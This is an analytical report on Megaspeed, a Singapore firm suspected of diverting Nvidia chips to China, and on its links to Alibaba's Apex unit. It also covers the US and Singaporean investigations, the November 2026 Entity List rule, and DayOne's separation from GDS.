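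The internal records confirm that Apex contracted for computing power but, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), do not identify the end users or show whether Chinese companies logged in remotely. The contracts are so large that Alibaba very probably wanted much of the capacity for its own AI models, though Apex could in principle have used it for Alibaba's customers in Southeast Asia.

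Nvidia has not disputed that Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips. After a visit in October 2025, it described the business as "a small commercial cloud" of a kind that US rules allow. The legal claim was reasonable for ordinary rentals at the time, but "small" is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

### Shipping chips into China

No public document shows that a Megaspeed server entered China. The suspicion that some did is based on hardware that seemed to be in the wrong place or not in use.

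In September 2024 an American official visited Megaspeed's data center at Sedenak and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, according to three unnamed people familiar with the inspection. Smugglers sometimes show inspectors their hardware and then ship it elsewhere, and boxed servers are easier to move. But servers also stay in boxes when a building isn't ready, and Megaspeed had been receiving large shipments for only about three months. The same three people acknowledged that officials had no conclusive evidence of diversion.

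Bloomberg's reporters compared trade documents and company data with what they could learn about the data centers, and found that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known facilities seemed to hold. They reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia replied that it had inspected the data centers repeatedly and that all the chips were there. The internal records, which became public a year later, show that Megaspeed signed the YTL agreement in May 2025, after much of the hardware had arrived, and that the proposed 100-megawatt facility was not due until 2026. The company may have bought chips faster than it could find space for them, which would partly explain the gap.

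Megaspeed's orders also provide a rough check on the imports. If the 1,055 systems covered by the two big Apex deposits were standard racks of 72 Blackwell chips, as their price suggests, they would contain about 76,000 chips. The H100 and H200 servers ordered from Aivres would contain another 52,000 at the usual eight per server. The total of 128,000 is close to Bloomberg's count of 136,000 imported chips. Almost all the imported chips could therefore have gone into servers that Megaspeed had ordinary contracts for, and if Apex received what it paid for, few Blackwells were left over to smuggle. But Reuters could not establish which of the contracts the parties carried out, and a signed contract doesn't prove that a server is still in Johor.

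Culper made a more serious allegation in May 2026. Bridge Data Centres had reportedly dropped Megaspeed as a tenant a month earlier without giving a reason, and one of Culper's sources suggested that Bridge had caught Megaspeed installing "dummy servers" and diverting the real ones. The claim rests on one anonymous source speaking to a firm that would profit from it. But the internal records later supported part of what a Megaspeed employee told Culper. The employee said that Megaspeed was an important customer of YTL and hid the relationship, and the records confirmed that the two companies had a large contract.

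The most concrete evidence of chips in China comes from a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. In 2025, Bloomberg found a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding, claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia and advertised jobs near the site working on restricted Nvidia chips. *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg then used loan documents to find Blackwell hardware inside the data center. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 rack, identified by its serial number, as collateral for a $14 million loan. Another company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency.

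Somebody probably broke US law by sending these chips to China, but it is not clear that Megaspeed did. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. It also quotes Shuoyao as calling its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Culper lists Gigabyte's server business, Giga Computing, among the suppliers of Speedmatrix, so the rack could conceivably have gone through Malaysia. But Gigabyte has many other customers, and matching the rack's serial number to a Megaspeed shipment would be much better evidence than a shared supplier.

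Megaspeed, which denies breaking any law, has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census that listed serial numbers and locations could settle most of the argument about missing hardware if someone other than Megaspeed's lawyers could check it.

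### Megaspeed's five ties to China

7Road sold Megaspeed in 2023, which ended their ownership tie on paper. The tie ended in practice only if Tan holds Swiftdata for himself. The deposits also matter, because a company can depend on a Chinese group for nearly all its money even if that group owns no shares in it.

Megaspeed's customers are mainly Chinese, and Alibaba seems to be by far the most important. Megaspeed had no revenue when it left 7Road, and its ties to Alibaba have grown stronger since then.

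Most of the hardware is probably in Malaysia, with smaller amounts elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The Shanghai racks would change this assessment only if someone showed that they came from Megaspeed.

Little is known about Megaspeed's engineers or any software it has written. Only two employees were present when The New York Times visited the Singapore office, and The Straits Times saw no activity there. An administrator at the Johor office could not tell a reporter what the company did. Data center operators and customers can do much of the work of keeping the servers running. The job advertisements in Shanghai may point to a technical team there, if the company with the same branding was part of the business.

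Management is the tie that matters most for the American headquarters test. The human resources manager said that most of the firm's directors lived in China and seldom came to Singapore. The filings list only Tan as a director, so the manager must either have meant people who ran the company without appearing in its records or have used "directors" loosely. If the people in charge worked in Shanghai, Megaspeed arguably had its headquarters there and needed a license for every controlled chip it bought. Nvidia and Aivres could reply that BIS had never defined "headquartered".

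## Megaspeed: the investigations and the American blacklisting

The US government has investigated Megaspeed since 2024, and Singapore's authorities have done so since February 2025. By late November 2026 neither had charged the company with a crime. BIS still put it on the Entity List on November 23, a step that requires much weaker evidence than a criminal conviction.

### The American inquiry and Nvidia's "no sell" list

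The fullest American account is a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which the Department of Justice (2026) posted on November 17. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. The departments did not specify the activity or the month the investigation opened. Megaspeed's large shipments began only in June 2024, so officials probably noticed the company within about six months of that.

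The investigations did not stop Megaspeed from buying. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The indirect sales mattered most, because Megaspeed got most of its servers from the manufacturer Aivres. If Bloomberg's dates are right, the request came late, because Megaspeed did most of its buying that same spring.

In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The departments give no reason, and a company may well drop a customer as a precaution once investigators start asking about it. Nvidia later confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but that means little if Nvidia was refusing to supply it. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, gave another explanation in a letter to the commerce secretary that October, writing that Megaspeed stopped ordering once officials in Malaysia and Singapore began to crack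 down on smuggling (Cotton, 2025). He also asked Commerce to investigate the company, apparently unaware that it had already begun to do so the year before.

The "no sell" list may not have covered servers from other manufacturers. The large Blackwell order from Aivres in Megaspeed's internal records dates from July 2025, a month after Nvidia's decision. It is unclear whether Aivres delivered the servers. If it did, either the chips came from stock it already had or Nvidia was still supplying Megaspeed indirectly.

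### The visit of June 24, 2025

BIS agents visited Megaspeed on June 24, 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang. The American departments call this an "enforcement action" that BIS carried out with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (November 12, 2026), describes it as a voluntary check by BIS and says this was how Singapore first learned of American interest in the company. If so, the Americans had investigated a Singapore company for at least about six months without telling Singapore.

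The two governments agree that Huang was running Megaspeed, which matters for the company's legal position. Its filings name Tan Yong Pong as managing director from November 2023, but the American departments call Huang the chief executive in June 2025, and the ministry calls her the chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" at the time. The ministry also describes her as a Hong Kong resident who was not based in Singapore.

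Hong Kong counts as China under the chip rules. If a company's headquarters are where its top managers work, the ministry's description is some of the best public evidence that Megaspeed failed the American headquarters test. It isn't conclusive, because a Hong Kong resident can work elsewhere and the ministry does not say where Huang worked.

### What an end-use check can establish

In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and are used as stated. A visit and a serial number may be enough to check a single machine tool, but Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 chips, by Bloomberg's count.

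Most of those chips were also outside Singapore. According to the ministry, the servers under investigation had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Singaporean officers are unlikely to have taken part in an inspection in Malaysia, so the June visit was presumably to Megaspeed's Singapore office. The agents could read records and question Huang there, but they could not count servers. Neither government has published the findings.

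Inspectors in the right building could check a random sample of servers instead of every chip. Megaspeed's four largest orders for H100 and H200 servers add up to about 6,500 machines. If Aivres delivered all of them and 5 percent had since gone to China, inspectors who picked 60 serial numbers at random and asked to see each server would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent of the servers had gone, holding roughly 520 chips, the chance would fall to about 45 percent, and inspectors would need to ask for about 300 servers to raise it to 95 percent again.

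Checking serial numbers works only if the inspectors choose them from a list that the company did not write, such as sales records from Nvidia and Aivres. Inspectors learn much less if the company decides what to show them. They would also have to open the servers or see them running, since a correctly labelled case can be empty. Even a thorough check shows only what was there that day, and the servers could be moved the next morning.

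Nor does finding a server in its rack show who is using it remotely. For that, inspectors would need customer contracts and login records.

A company can refuse a voluntary check, but at some risk. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) earlier blacklisted a group of other companies, its enforcement chief at the time, Matthew Axelrod, warned in an agency release that foreign companies that delay or evade end-use checks "will face consequences".

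### Singapore's investigation

Singapore's police and customs were already investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over suspected false declarations connected with server purchases when the Americans arrived. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so sending a server to China would not in itself have been an offense, but lying about its destination might be. The police therefore had to find out whether the servers had left Malaysia, contrary to what the companies had declared. In October 2025, the police publicly confirmed that they were investigating Megaspeed.

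The police interviewed Huang on the day of the American visit and took her passport, because she did not live in Singapore and might leave the country. They returned it eight months later. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. If so, she left while the police still had her passport.

The police had trouble getting the records they needed from abroad to trace the servers. The ministry complains that Supermicro, an American server maker, provided limited cooperation. Singaporean officials raised this with the US authorities on July 7, 2025, and since September they have repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help, with little result. It is unclear why Supermicro's records were so important, since Megaspeed's main known supplier was Aivres. The records may concern the other companies under investigation, or Megaspeed may also have bought from Supermicro.

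In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any offense connected with the declarations. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) links this conclusion to the limited information that Singapore had received. The conclusion doesn't clear Huang, because the police never got all the records they wanted, but it doesn't imply guilt either.

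The police decided that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. She left on February 26, the day they gave back her passport. The United States had its own criminal investigation by then, but there is no public sign that it had charged Huang or asked Singapore to keep her in the country.

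Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, whom the ministry does not name. None of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began, so the case could stay open for a long time. Indonesian police reportedly carried out a raid connected with Megaspeed in early 2026. Neither the American nor the Singaporean account mentions the raid, and it is hard to draw conclusions from it without knowing what the police were looking for.

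### The espionage allegation

Megaspeed became widely known in November 2026 because of a scandal at Nvidia. The scandal involved a reported relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The espionage claim is unproven, and according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), neither the US nor Singapore has confirmed that he was a target.

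The Ministry of Home Affairs states that Singapore did not investigate Alice Huang for espionage, while Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore had investigated and released her. The two statements are compatible, because the police investigated her over the server declarations. Wong's word "released" fits the return of her passport, although the ministry does not mention an arrest. Singapore has therefore neither cleared her of spying nor given any reason to suspect her of it.

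### Why the blacklisting took until November 2026

After the June 2025 visit, the Justice Department took over the lead in the criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official. Newtalk also cites a Financial Times report that Commerce had put off adding Megaspeed to the Entity List.

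The joint statement was meant to answer such reports. The departments wrote that they wanted to correct "inaccurate information", but Evertiq points out that they did not identify the reports they meant. They also gave no date for the handover, did not mention Teter, and did not claim that Commerce had kept working on the case. Passing a case to prosecutors is normal after a check like the one in June, but that doesn't rule out a long delay or pressure from Nvidia.

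Prosecutors can have a good reason to ask for a delay, since a company learns that it is under suspicion when it is blacklisted. But there was little left to keep secret after October 2025, when The New York Times published its findings about Megaspeed. Huang had known about the investigation since BIS agents questioned her that June.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on November 10, 2026. Jensen Huang resigned two days later. In their November 16 statement, the departments noted the public attention Megaspeed had received. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) adds that Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell had challenged Commerce's handling of the matter. BIS listed the company a week after the statement.

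The scandal is the most likely explanation for the timing. The last dated event in the joint statement is the June 2025 visit, so the government had known for more than a year about everything it chose to disclose. But BIS was also tightening its rules on rented computing that month, and might have listed Megaspeed soon anyway.

### Megaspeed's defense

Megaspeed published its defense on November 12, the day Jensen Huang resigned. It said it took its export control obligations "extremely seriously" and had cooperated with the US authorities. It also cited its American law firm's planned census of its chips, and said there was no verifiable evidence for the press reports about its business.

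Some of Megaspeed's account holds up. The June 2025 check was voluntary, and Huang was there in person. More than a year after asking for Nvidia's sales records, the American authorities had still not charged Megaspeed, and the public evidence that its chips reached China is circumstantial. But Singapore's police concluded that Megaspeed's chief executive had knowingly given them inaccurate information. Although Megaspeed's claim is about cooperating with the Americans, this finding makes it harder to trust.

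A convincing census has to start from the suppliers' sales records, because a list of the chips Megaspeed has now would omit any that have left. Somebody has to see the hardware for each serial number, and the counts at different data centers have to happen at about the same time so that nobody can show the same server twice. Some chips would be missing for innocent reasons, since companies return faulty servers and sell old ones. But if nearly every serial number matched a chip in the count, the smuggling allegation would be hard to sustain.

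Megaspeed could have ordered such a count at any time after the June 2025 check, but it announced this one almost 17 months later.

### The Entity List rule

BIS filed its rule on Monday, November 23, and it took effect the same day, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), which quotes the rule, gives the names of the seven companies:

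| Company | Country in the rule | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The main company |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Owns Megaspeed |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed customer |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Imports most of Megaspeed's hardware |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Unclear |
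| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Probably the Indonesian subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Thai company with the Megaspeed name |

"PT" is the usual label for an Indonesian company, so the entry under Malaysia is odd. Faisal (2026) reports in *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* that Malaysia's trade ministry recognizes only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian. BIS also lists "7Road International" as another name for both the Singapore and Thai companies, so a supplier that checks its customers by name will find them under their old name too.

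The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited a "significant risk" that these companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users or uses. It did not find that any of them had diverted a chip. In a rule on other companies, BIS explained that to blacklist a company it needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS relied on the last of these grounds for Megaspeed.

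A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides whom to list. It does not have to warn a company or hear its objections first. To convict Megaspeed of smuggling, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that particular chips went to a forbidden place and that the company knew it. The listing shows that officials from several departments took the risk seriously, but it gives outsiders no new evidence.

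### What the listing changes

All seven companies now face the usual Entity List restrictions, with a presumption of denial for every item covered by the EAR. The listing has a limited effect on new chips, because Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and since November 19, 2026 a seller has needed a license to send advanced chips to almost any Singapore buyer. It matters more for ordinary American equipment, such as network cards and spare parts, which the restrictions now also cover. Megaspeed can keep using the chips it acquired legally, but repairing its servers will get harder.

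BIS had to name the companies one by one because it has suspended the Affiliates Rule until January 2027. Until then, an American supplier can probably still sell ordinary goods to a Megaspeed subsidiary that isn't on the list. If the rule returns, it will cover every company in which Megaspeed or Swiftdata owns at least half. Listing Swiftdata matters partly because, if BIS had listed only Megaspeed, the owner could have set up an unrestricted sister company.

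Malaysia's response may hurt Megaspeed more than the American rule. On November 24 the trade ministry announced that the country's investment agency would advise every data center operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. Megaspeed keeps most of its servers in other companies' data centers. American export rules limit what it can buy, but losing that space would stop it from running servers it already has.

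The Malaysian notice is advice, not a ban, so operators such as YTL can choose whether to follow it. If they follow it, Megaspeed will have to move or sell tens of thousands of controlled chips. American rules cover both resales within Malaysia and shipments to other countries, but chips in transit are much easier to divert than chips running in a data center.

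## Apex and DayOne: an Alibaba-linked subsidiary and a data center spin-off

Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) is the only company with a confirmed Chinese parent among the seven that BIS blacklisted on November 23, 2026. It belongs to Alibaba, the Hangzhou e-commerce and cloud computing group, and rented computing power from Megaspeed. DayOne, a Singapore data center company that is not on the list, began as the foreign arm of the Chinese company GDS. GDS now owns less than a fifth of DayOne, but about 70 percent of DayOne's revenue reportedly comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

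### Who owns Apex

Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, uses corporate records to trace Apex's ownership. Apex dates from July 2023. Its direct owner is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding, also a Cayman company, which has contractual rights to the profits of Alibaba's business in China. Apex's registered address is in Lazada One, a Singapore building that Alibaba leases with Lazada, its Southeast Asian shopping business.

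The American headquarters test clearly covers Apex because Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou, and the Cayman companies don't change that. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply Apex with controlled chips. For about four months before that, Apex could have bought Nvidia's best chips for a data center in Singapore or Malaysia without a license, but there is no public evidence that it did.

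### What Apex paid Megaspeed for

Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that Megaspeed would rent AI computing power to Alibaba under this agreement. Apex paid up to nearly $474 million in advance on June 18, 2024, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week.

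Apex's later payments were much larger. Reuters estimated that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts showed $2.9 billion in deposits, and its internal records list $3.64 billion from Apex in March 2025. Together these sums exceed $6.5 billion, but the March entries amended an existing agreement, so they probably include money Apex had already paid.

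One entry comes close to showing that Megaspeed bought particular machines for Alibaba. The Straits Times reports that Apex's $1.1 billion supplementary agreement covered 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300 chips at 180 petaflops for standard 16-bit calculations, so 249 racks would provide 44,820 petaflops. Megaspeed's July 2025 order from Aivres included 249 GB300 modules. The match can hardly be a coincidence, whether or not the parties carried out the contracts.

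Buying machines to fill a customer's order is normal for a cloud company, and most of the known terms look like rental terms. The deposits were refundable, and Megaspeed's records include a $50 million refund. The records also list monthly service agreements worth $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024, but a buyer would not normally pay monthly to use its own servers. The person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that such deposits are standard for "neoclouds", young companies that rent out AI chips and buy them only once they have a guaranteed customer.

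The deposits roughly equaled the full price of the hardware. Apex's contracts were probably rentals in form, but deposits that large made Megaspeed's purchases close to buying on Alibaba's behalf. AsiaOne notes that the 2023 US rules were meant to curb that kind of buying.

The security for the deposits raises a similar problem. Cheong and Liang found a pledge of Speedmatrix's equipment, while the records Bloomberg cites describe a pledge of shares in Speedmatrix. Both pledges could exist. If Speedmatrix had defaulted, Apex could have claimed servers that it was not allowed to buy. Now that Apex is on the Entity List, it would need a license even to take over American hardware within Malaysia, and BIS would presumably refuse, so the pledge has lost much of its value.

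### Alibaba's reply

Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". The available records are consistent with this denial, since none shows hardware reaching China. But BIS listed Apex over a risk of diversion rather than a finding that it had occurred, and Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that the specific reasons for including Apex are unclear. Alibaba also did not say in its reply who used the computing power that Apex rented.

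BIS may have worried about Alibaba itself. Four days before the listing, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarized a New York Times report that Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, which had co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military. Alibaba called the report "groundless", and BIS did not cite it.

Alibaba says it will "seek all legal avenues". After the Pentagon put it on a separate list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, Alibaba sued, and in October a federal judge in California blocked some of the related lobbying restrictions, according to Guancha's *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026). A case against BIS would be harder, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the usual court review.

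The BIS rule names Apex but not its parent, Alibaba, and an Entity List entry does not extend to a company's owner. Alibaba could sign its next rental contract through another subsidiary, if the November 2026 rule on rented computing allows the rental. That rule probably matters more to Alibaba than the listing. Even before the listing, Alibaba expected its AI revenue growth to slow in 2027 and recover by 2028, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* (2026). The company hopes its own chips will eventually make up for the limits on remote access.

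### Apex's five ties to China

Apex is Chinese-owned, and most of the demand it serves is very probably Chinese too, since the person close to Alibaba said the computing power was for Alibaba. Its hardware tie to China is weaker. The servers Megaspeed supplied were in Southeast Asia and belonged to Megaspeed, and the known records do not show Apex as an owner of chips or data centers.

Press accounts of the filings don't name Apex's directors or describe its staff. The directors matter less than Megaspeed's, because Apex fails the headquarters test regardless of who they are. Apex may not need engineers if it only signs contracts and pays deposits, and the people who use the computing power probably work elsewhere in Alibaba.

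Apex is a poor example of Singapore-washing. Its filings name its Chinese parent, and its address is in a building that Alibaba leases. Apex gave Alibaba a Singapore company that could sign contracts with Megaspeed, but it did not make Alibaba look less Chinese.

### Landlords and owners of chips

A data center landlord supplies a building, electricity and cooling. A cloud company, often the landlord's tenant, owns the chips and rents out computing power. Megaspeed, for example, agreed to lease space for its servers in Malaysia and rented computing power to Apex.

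DayOne leases data center capacity to customers who install and run their own servers, according to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), an account of the company's filing for a US stock market listing. DayOne finds land and power, builds a data center and leases capacity by the megawatt, usually for 10 to 15 years. Customers must pay for the capacity even if they don't use it, and DayOne generally passes on the cost of the electricity they consume.

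GDS has the same business model in China. DoNews' *万国数据474亿有息负债压顶，靠DayOne赚了30亿、AI算力爆发主营利润却下滑* contrasts it with a Chinese competitor, 润泽科技, which also rents out computing power. 润泽科技 buys the servers itself once it has a firm order, so it has to obtain the chips as well as the building.

The headquarters test applies to chip exports, so a landlord that buys no chips has little need to pass it, but its tenants need to. If ByteDance wants to install its own Nvidia servers in a DayOne building in Johor, the seller needs a license, regardless of who owns DayOne. Asia Times cites industry experts who say Chinese companies can easily get access to Nvidia's best chips in Southeast Asia this way, but doing so is legal only with that license.

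A landlord still has to care what its tenants install, because the American ban on knowingly dealing in illegally exported goods covers storing and servicing them. DayOne may have had this problem with Megaspeed. The internal records include a $66 million Malaysian lease with GDS, which had put its foreign data centers into the company that became DayOne, so DayOne was probably the landlord. The records of the lease don't show that DayOne knew of anything illegal, or that the parties carried out the lease.

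### How DayOne separated from GDS

William Huang founded GDS in 2006. The company listed on Nasdaq in 2016, and in 2021 it acquired sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. In May 2022 it set up a company headquartered in Singapore, soon renamed GDS International, to own and run all its data centers outside mainland China. GDS International became DayOne on January 1, 2025.

GDS's stake in DayOne fell as DayOne raised money from other investors, to 52.7 percent after the first funding round in 2024 and 35.6 percent after the second, later that year. 观点网's *万国数据旗下DayOne传保密提交美国IPO申请拟集资约50亿美元* (2026) explains that the second round turned DayOne from a GDS subsidiary into a company in which GDS held a minority stake. A third round had raised $4.5 billion by June 2026. Beck's *Singapore Data Center Co. Raises $4.5B In Series C Offering* (2026) names the investment firm Coatue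 among the large shareholders that led it. GDS then held about 19.4 percent, while Coatue and entities linked to Hillhouse, an investment firm founded in Beijing, held about 19.5 percent each.

DayOne needed outside money. In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.11 billion on construction, land and equipment, while its operations generated only $14 million in cash, according to *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026). Issuing new shares would have reduced the percentage stake of GDS, DayOne's Chinese parent, even if nobody had wanted GDS to leave.

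In 2026, DayOne bought back some of its shares from GDS for $385 million, which is odd for a company that was raising billions to build data centers. At the $9.4 billion valuation that DoNews gives, those shares were about 4 percent of the company, and without the buyback GDS would probably still be the largest shareholder. DayOne may have wanted to look less Chinese before its American listing. But GDS had its own reason to sell, because it has 47.4 billion yuan in interest-bearing debt.

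### DayOne's five ties to China

No shareholder owns a majority of DayOne. GDS and the Hillhouse entities together own about 39 percent. Coatue, another shareholder, is American. The total Chinese share could be higher than 39 percent, depending on who the smaller investors are.

It is less clear who controls DayOne's board, because press accounts of the filing give the main shareholdings but not the board seats or voting rights. Gary Wojtaszek, an American GDS director who used to run the US data center company CyrusOne, told Asia Times that he had been on DayOne's board since the company was established. If DayOne has not gone public by the end of 2030, a specified majority of its preferred shareholders can make it start a formal process for investors to sell their stakes.

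DayOne needs people who can design, build and maintain data centers, and accounts of its filing don't break down its staff by country. Software is a smaller concern than at Manus, because DayOne's tenants run their own. But DayOne has loosened its business links with GDS. Part of its recent losses came from ending an arrangement under which GDS supported its customers.

One customer provided 69.4 percent of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and 69.2 percent in the first half of 2026. The filing describes it as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform, and The Information identifies it as ByteDance. The relationship began with GDS, which won ByteDance's business in 2020, before expanding into Southeast Asia. Oracle, an American cloud company, provided another 15 percent in the first half of 2026. Oracle can rent out the equipment it installs, so its customers may also include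 Chinese companies.

Nearly all of DayOne's data centers are outside China. The company had about 962 megawatts in service in September 2026, with sites in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Japan, Finland and Spain, among other places. The exception is Hong Kong, where DayOne has a data center that it borrowed about $237 million to refinance and expand in November 2026.

It is unclear how many controlled chips are in these buildings. ByteDance has booked 838 megawatts in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, and 杨 (2026), in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*, says the capacity is for video and e-commerce. Those services can run largely on ordinary processors, although recommending videos also takes AI chips. In 2026, ByteDance reportedly received US permission for up to 100,000 H200 chips. That many would need about 130 megawatts, or 15 percent of what it has booked. No public record shows where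 those chips went.

### What a smaller Chinese stake changes

DayOne had its headquarters in Singapore from 2022, but it failed the headquarters test as long as GDS, its Chinese parent, owned most of it. Once GDS's stake was down to 35.6 percent, DayOne had a good argument that it passed, and at 19.4 percent the argument is much stronger. Alibaba could also sell down its stake in Apex, but it would have to give up control of a company that exists to serve it.

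For a landlord, the main benefit is raising money. American investors can buy shares in DayOne without putting most of their money into a Chinese group's subsidiary. The listing would also reduce GDS's stake again, though in October DayOne was reportedly considering a smaller offering or a delay.

DayOne's new shareholders have not reduced its dependence on ByteDance, and they have a financial interest in keeping such a large customer. ByteDance has no reported stake in DayOne, but it can influence where and how fast DayOne builds because few other customers could fill so much space. The long contracts limit that influence, since ByteDance has to pay even if it leaves the buildings empty, but they also make it hard for DayOne to replace ByteDance quickly.

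DayOne can reduce its reliance on ByteDance, its main tenant, by signing other tenants, much as it diluted its parent GDS's stake by bringing in other investors. ByteDance accounts for less than half of the commitments in DayOne's future contracts. One of the newer projects is a 360-megawatt AI campus on Batam with Firmus, an Australian company backed by Nvidia. But ByteDance's share can fall without ByteDance using any less. ByteDance's 838 megawatts are already close to DayOne's entire capacity in service in September 2026, and any American limit on serving Chinese tenants would affect DayOne even if GDS sold its remaining stake.

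## How Singapore's authorities treat these companies

Apex, Megaspeed and DayOne are Singapore companies, but most of the servers they rent, own or house are in other countries. Singapore's government tries to attract AI companies from both China and the United States. It leaves the enforcement of American export controls to the United States, but prosecutes people who lie to suppliers or customs officers about where chips are going.

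### What Singapore offers AI companies

Singapore offers American companies the same fast work passes and tax breaks on intellectual property that attract Chinese startups. Milli Chronicle's *Singapore emerges as neutral AI hub amid intensifying US-China tech rivalry* lists OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and Meta's Superintelligence Labs among those with operations in the city. American companies have had more reason to come since the Trump administration made it harder to bring foreign staff to the United States by changing the rules for the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers.

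Singapore's support for companies does not seem to depend on where they come from. Topview began in Hangzhou, but its chief executive belongs to a Singapore government program for experienced founders. The nationality of a company's staff can matter, however. The points system that Singapore introduced for work passes in 2023 gives an applicant no diversity points if people of the same nationality already make up a quarter or more of the company's professional staff, though the smallest companies are exempt from this test. A startup that brings a large team from China must then earn its points in other ways, such as by paying higher salaries.

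During a visit to Beijing on November 21, 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong described the kind of Chinese company Singapore wants, praising those that deploy technology in Singapore, add value to its economy and employ Singaporeans (Yew, 2026, *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*). Manus, which hired engineers in Singapore, fits this description fairly well, while Megaspeed, whose Singapore office is nearly empty, fits it badly. Wong did not announce any test that officials would apply before a company could register.

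### The policy on foreign export controls

In its November 2026 statement on Megaspeed, the Ministry of Home Affairs wrote that Singapore does not enforce other countries' "unilateral" export controls. The ministry still expects companies to take these controls into account, and does not condone getting around them "through fraud or dishonest practices". Singapore does enforce United Nations sanctions, and it controls some strategic goods under its own law.

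The issue became prominent in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and powerful AI model and American officials asked whether it had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore. Singapore's government replied that it expected American companies like Nvidia to comply with US export controls and Singapore's laws, according to the Lowy Institute. It also passed on Nvidia's explanation that many customers use their Singapore offices to buy chips for products that go to the United States and other Western countries.

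On March 3, 2025, K Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, discussed a criminal case over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The accused had allegedly misled the suppliers about who would use the servers, which went from Singapore to Malaysia. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that Shanmugam described the inquiry as independent and not directly tied to US export controls. The inquiry began with an anonymous tip.

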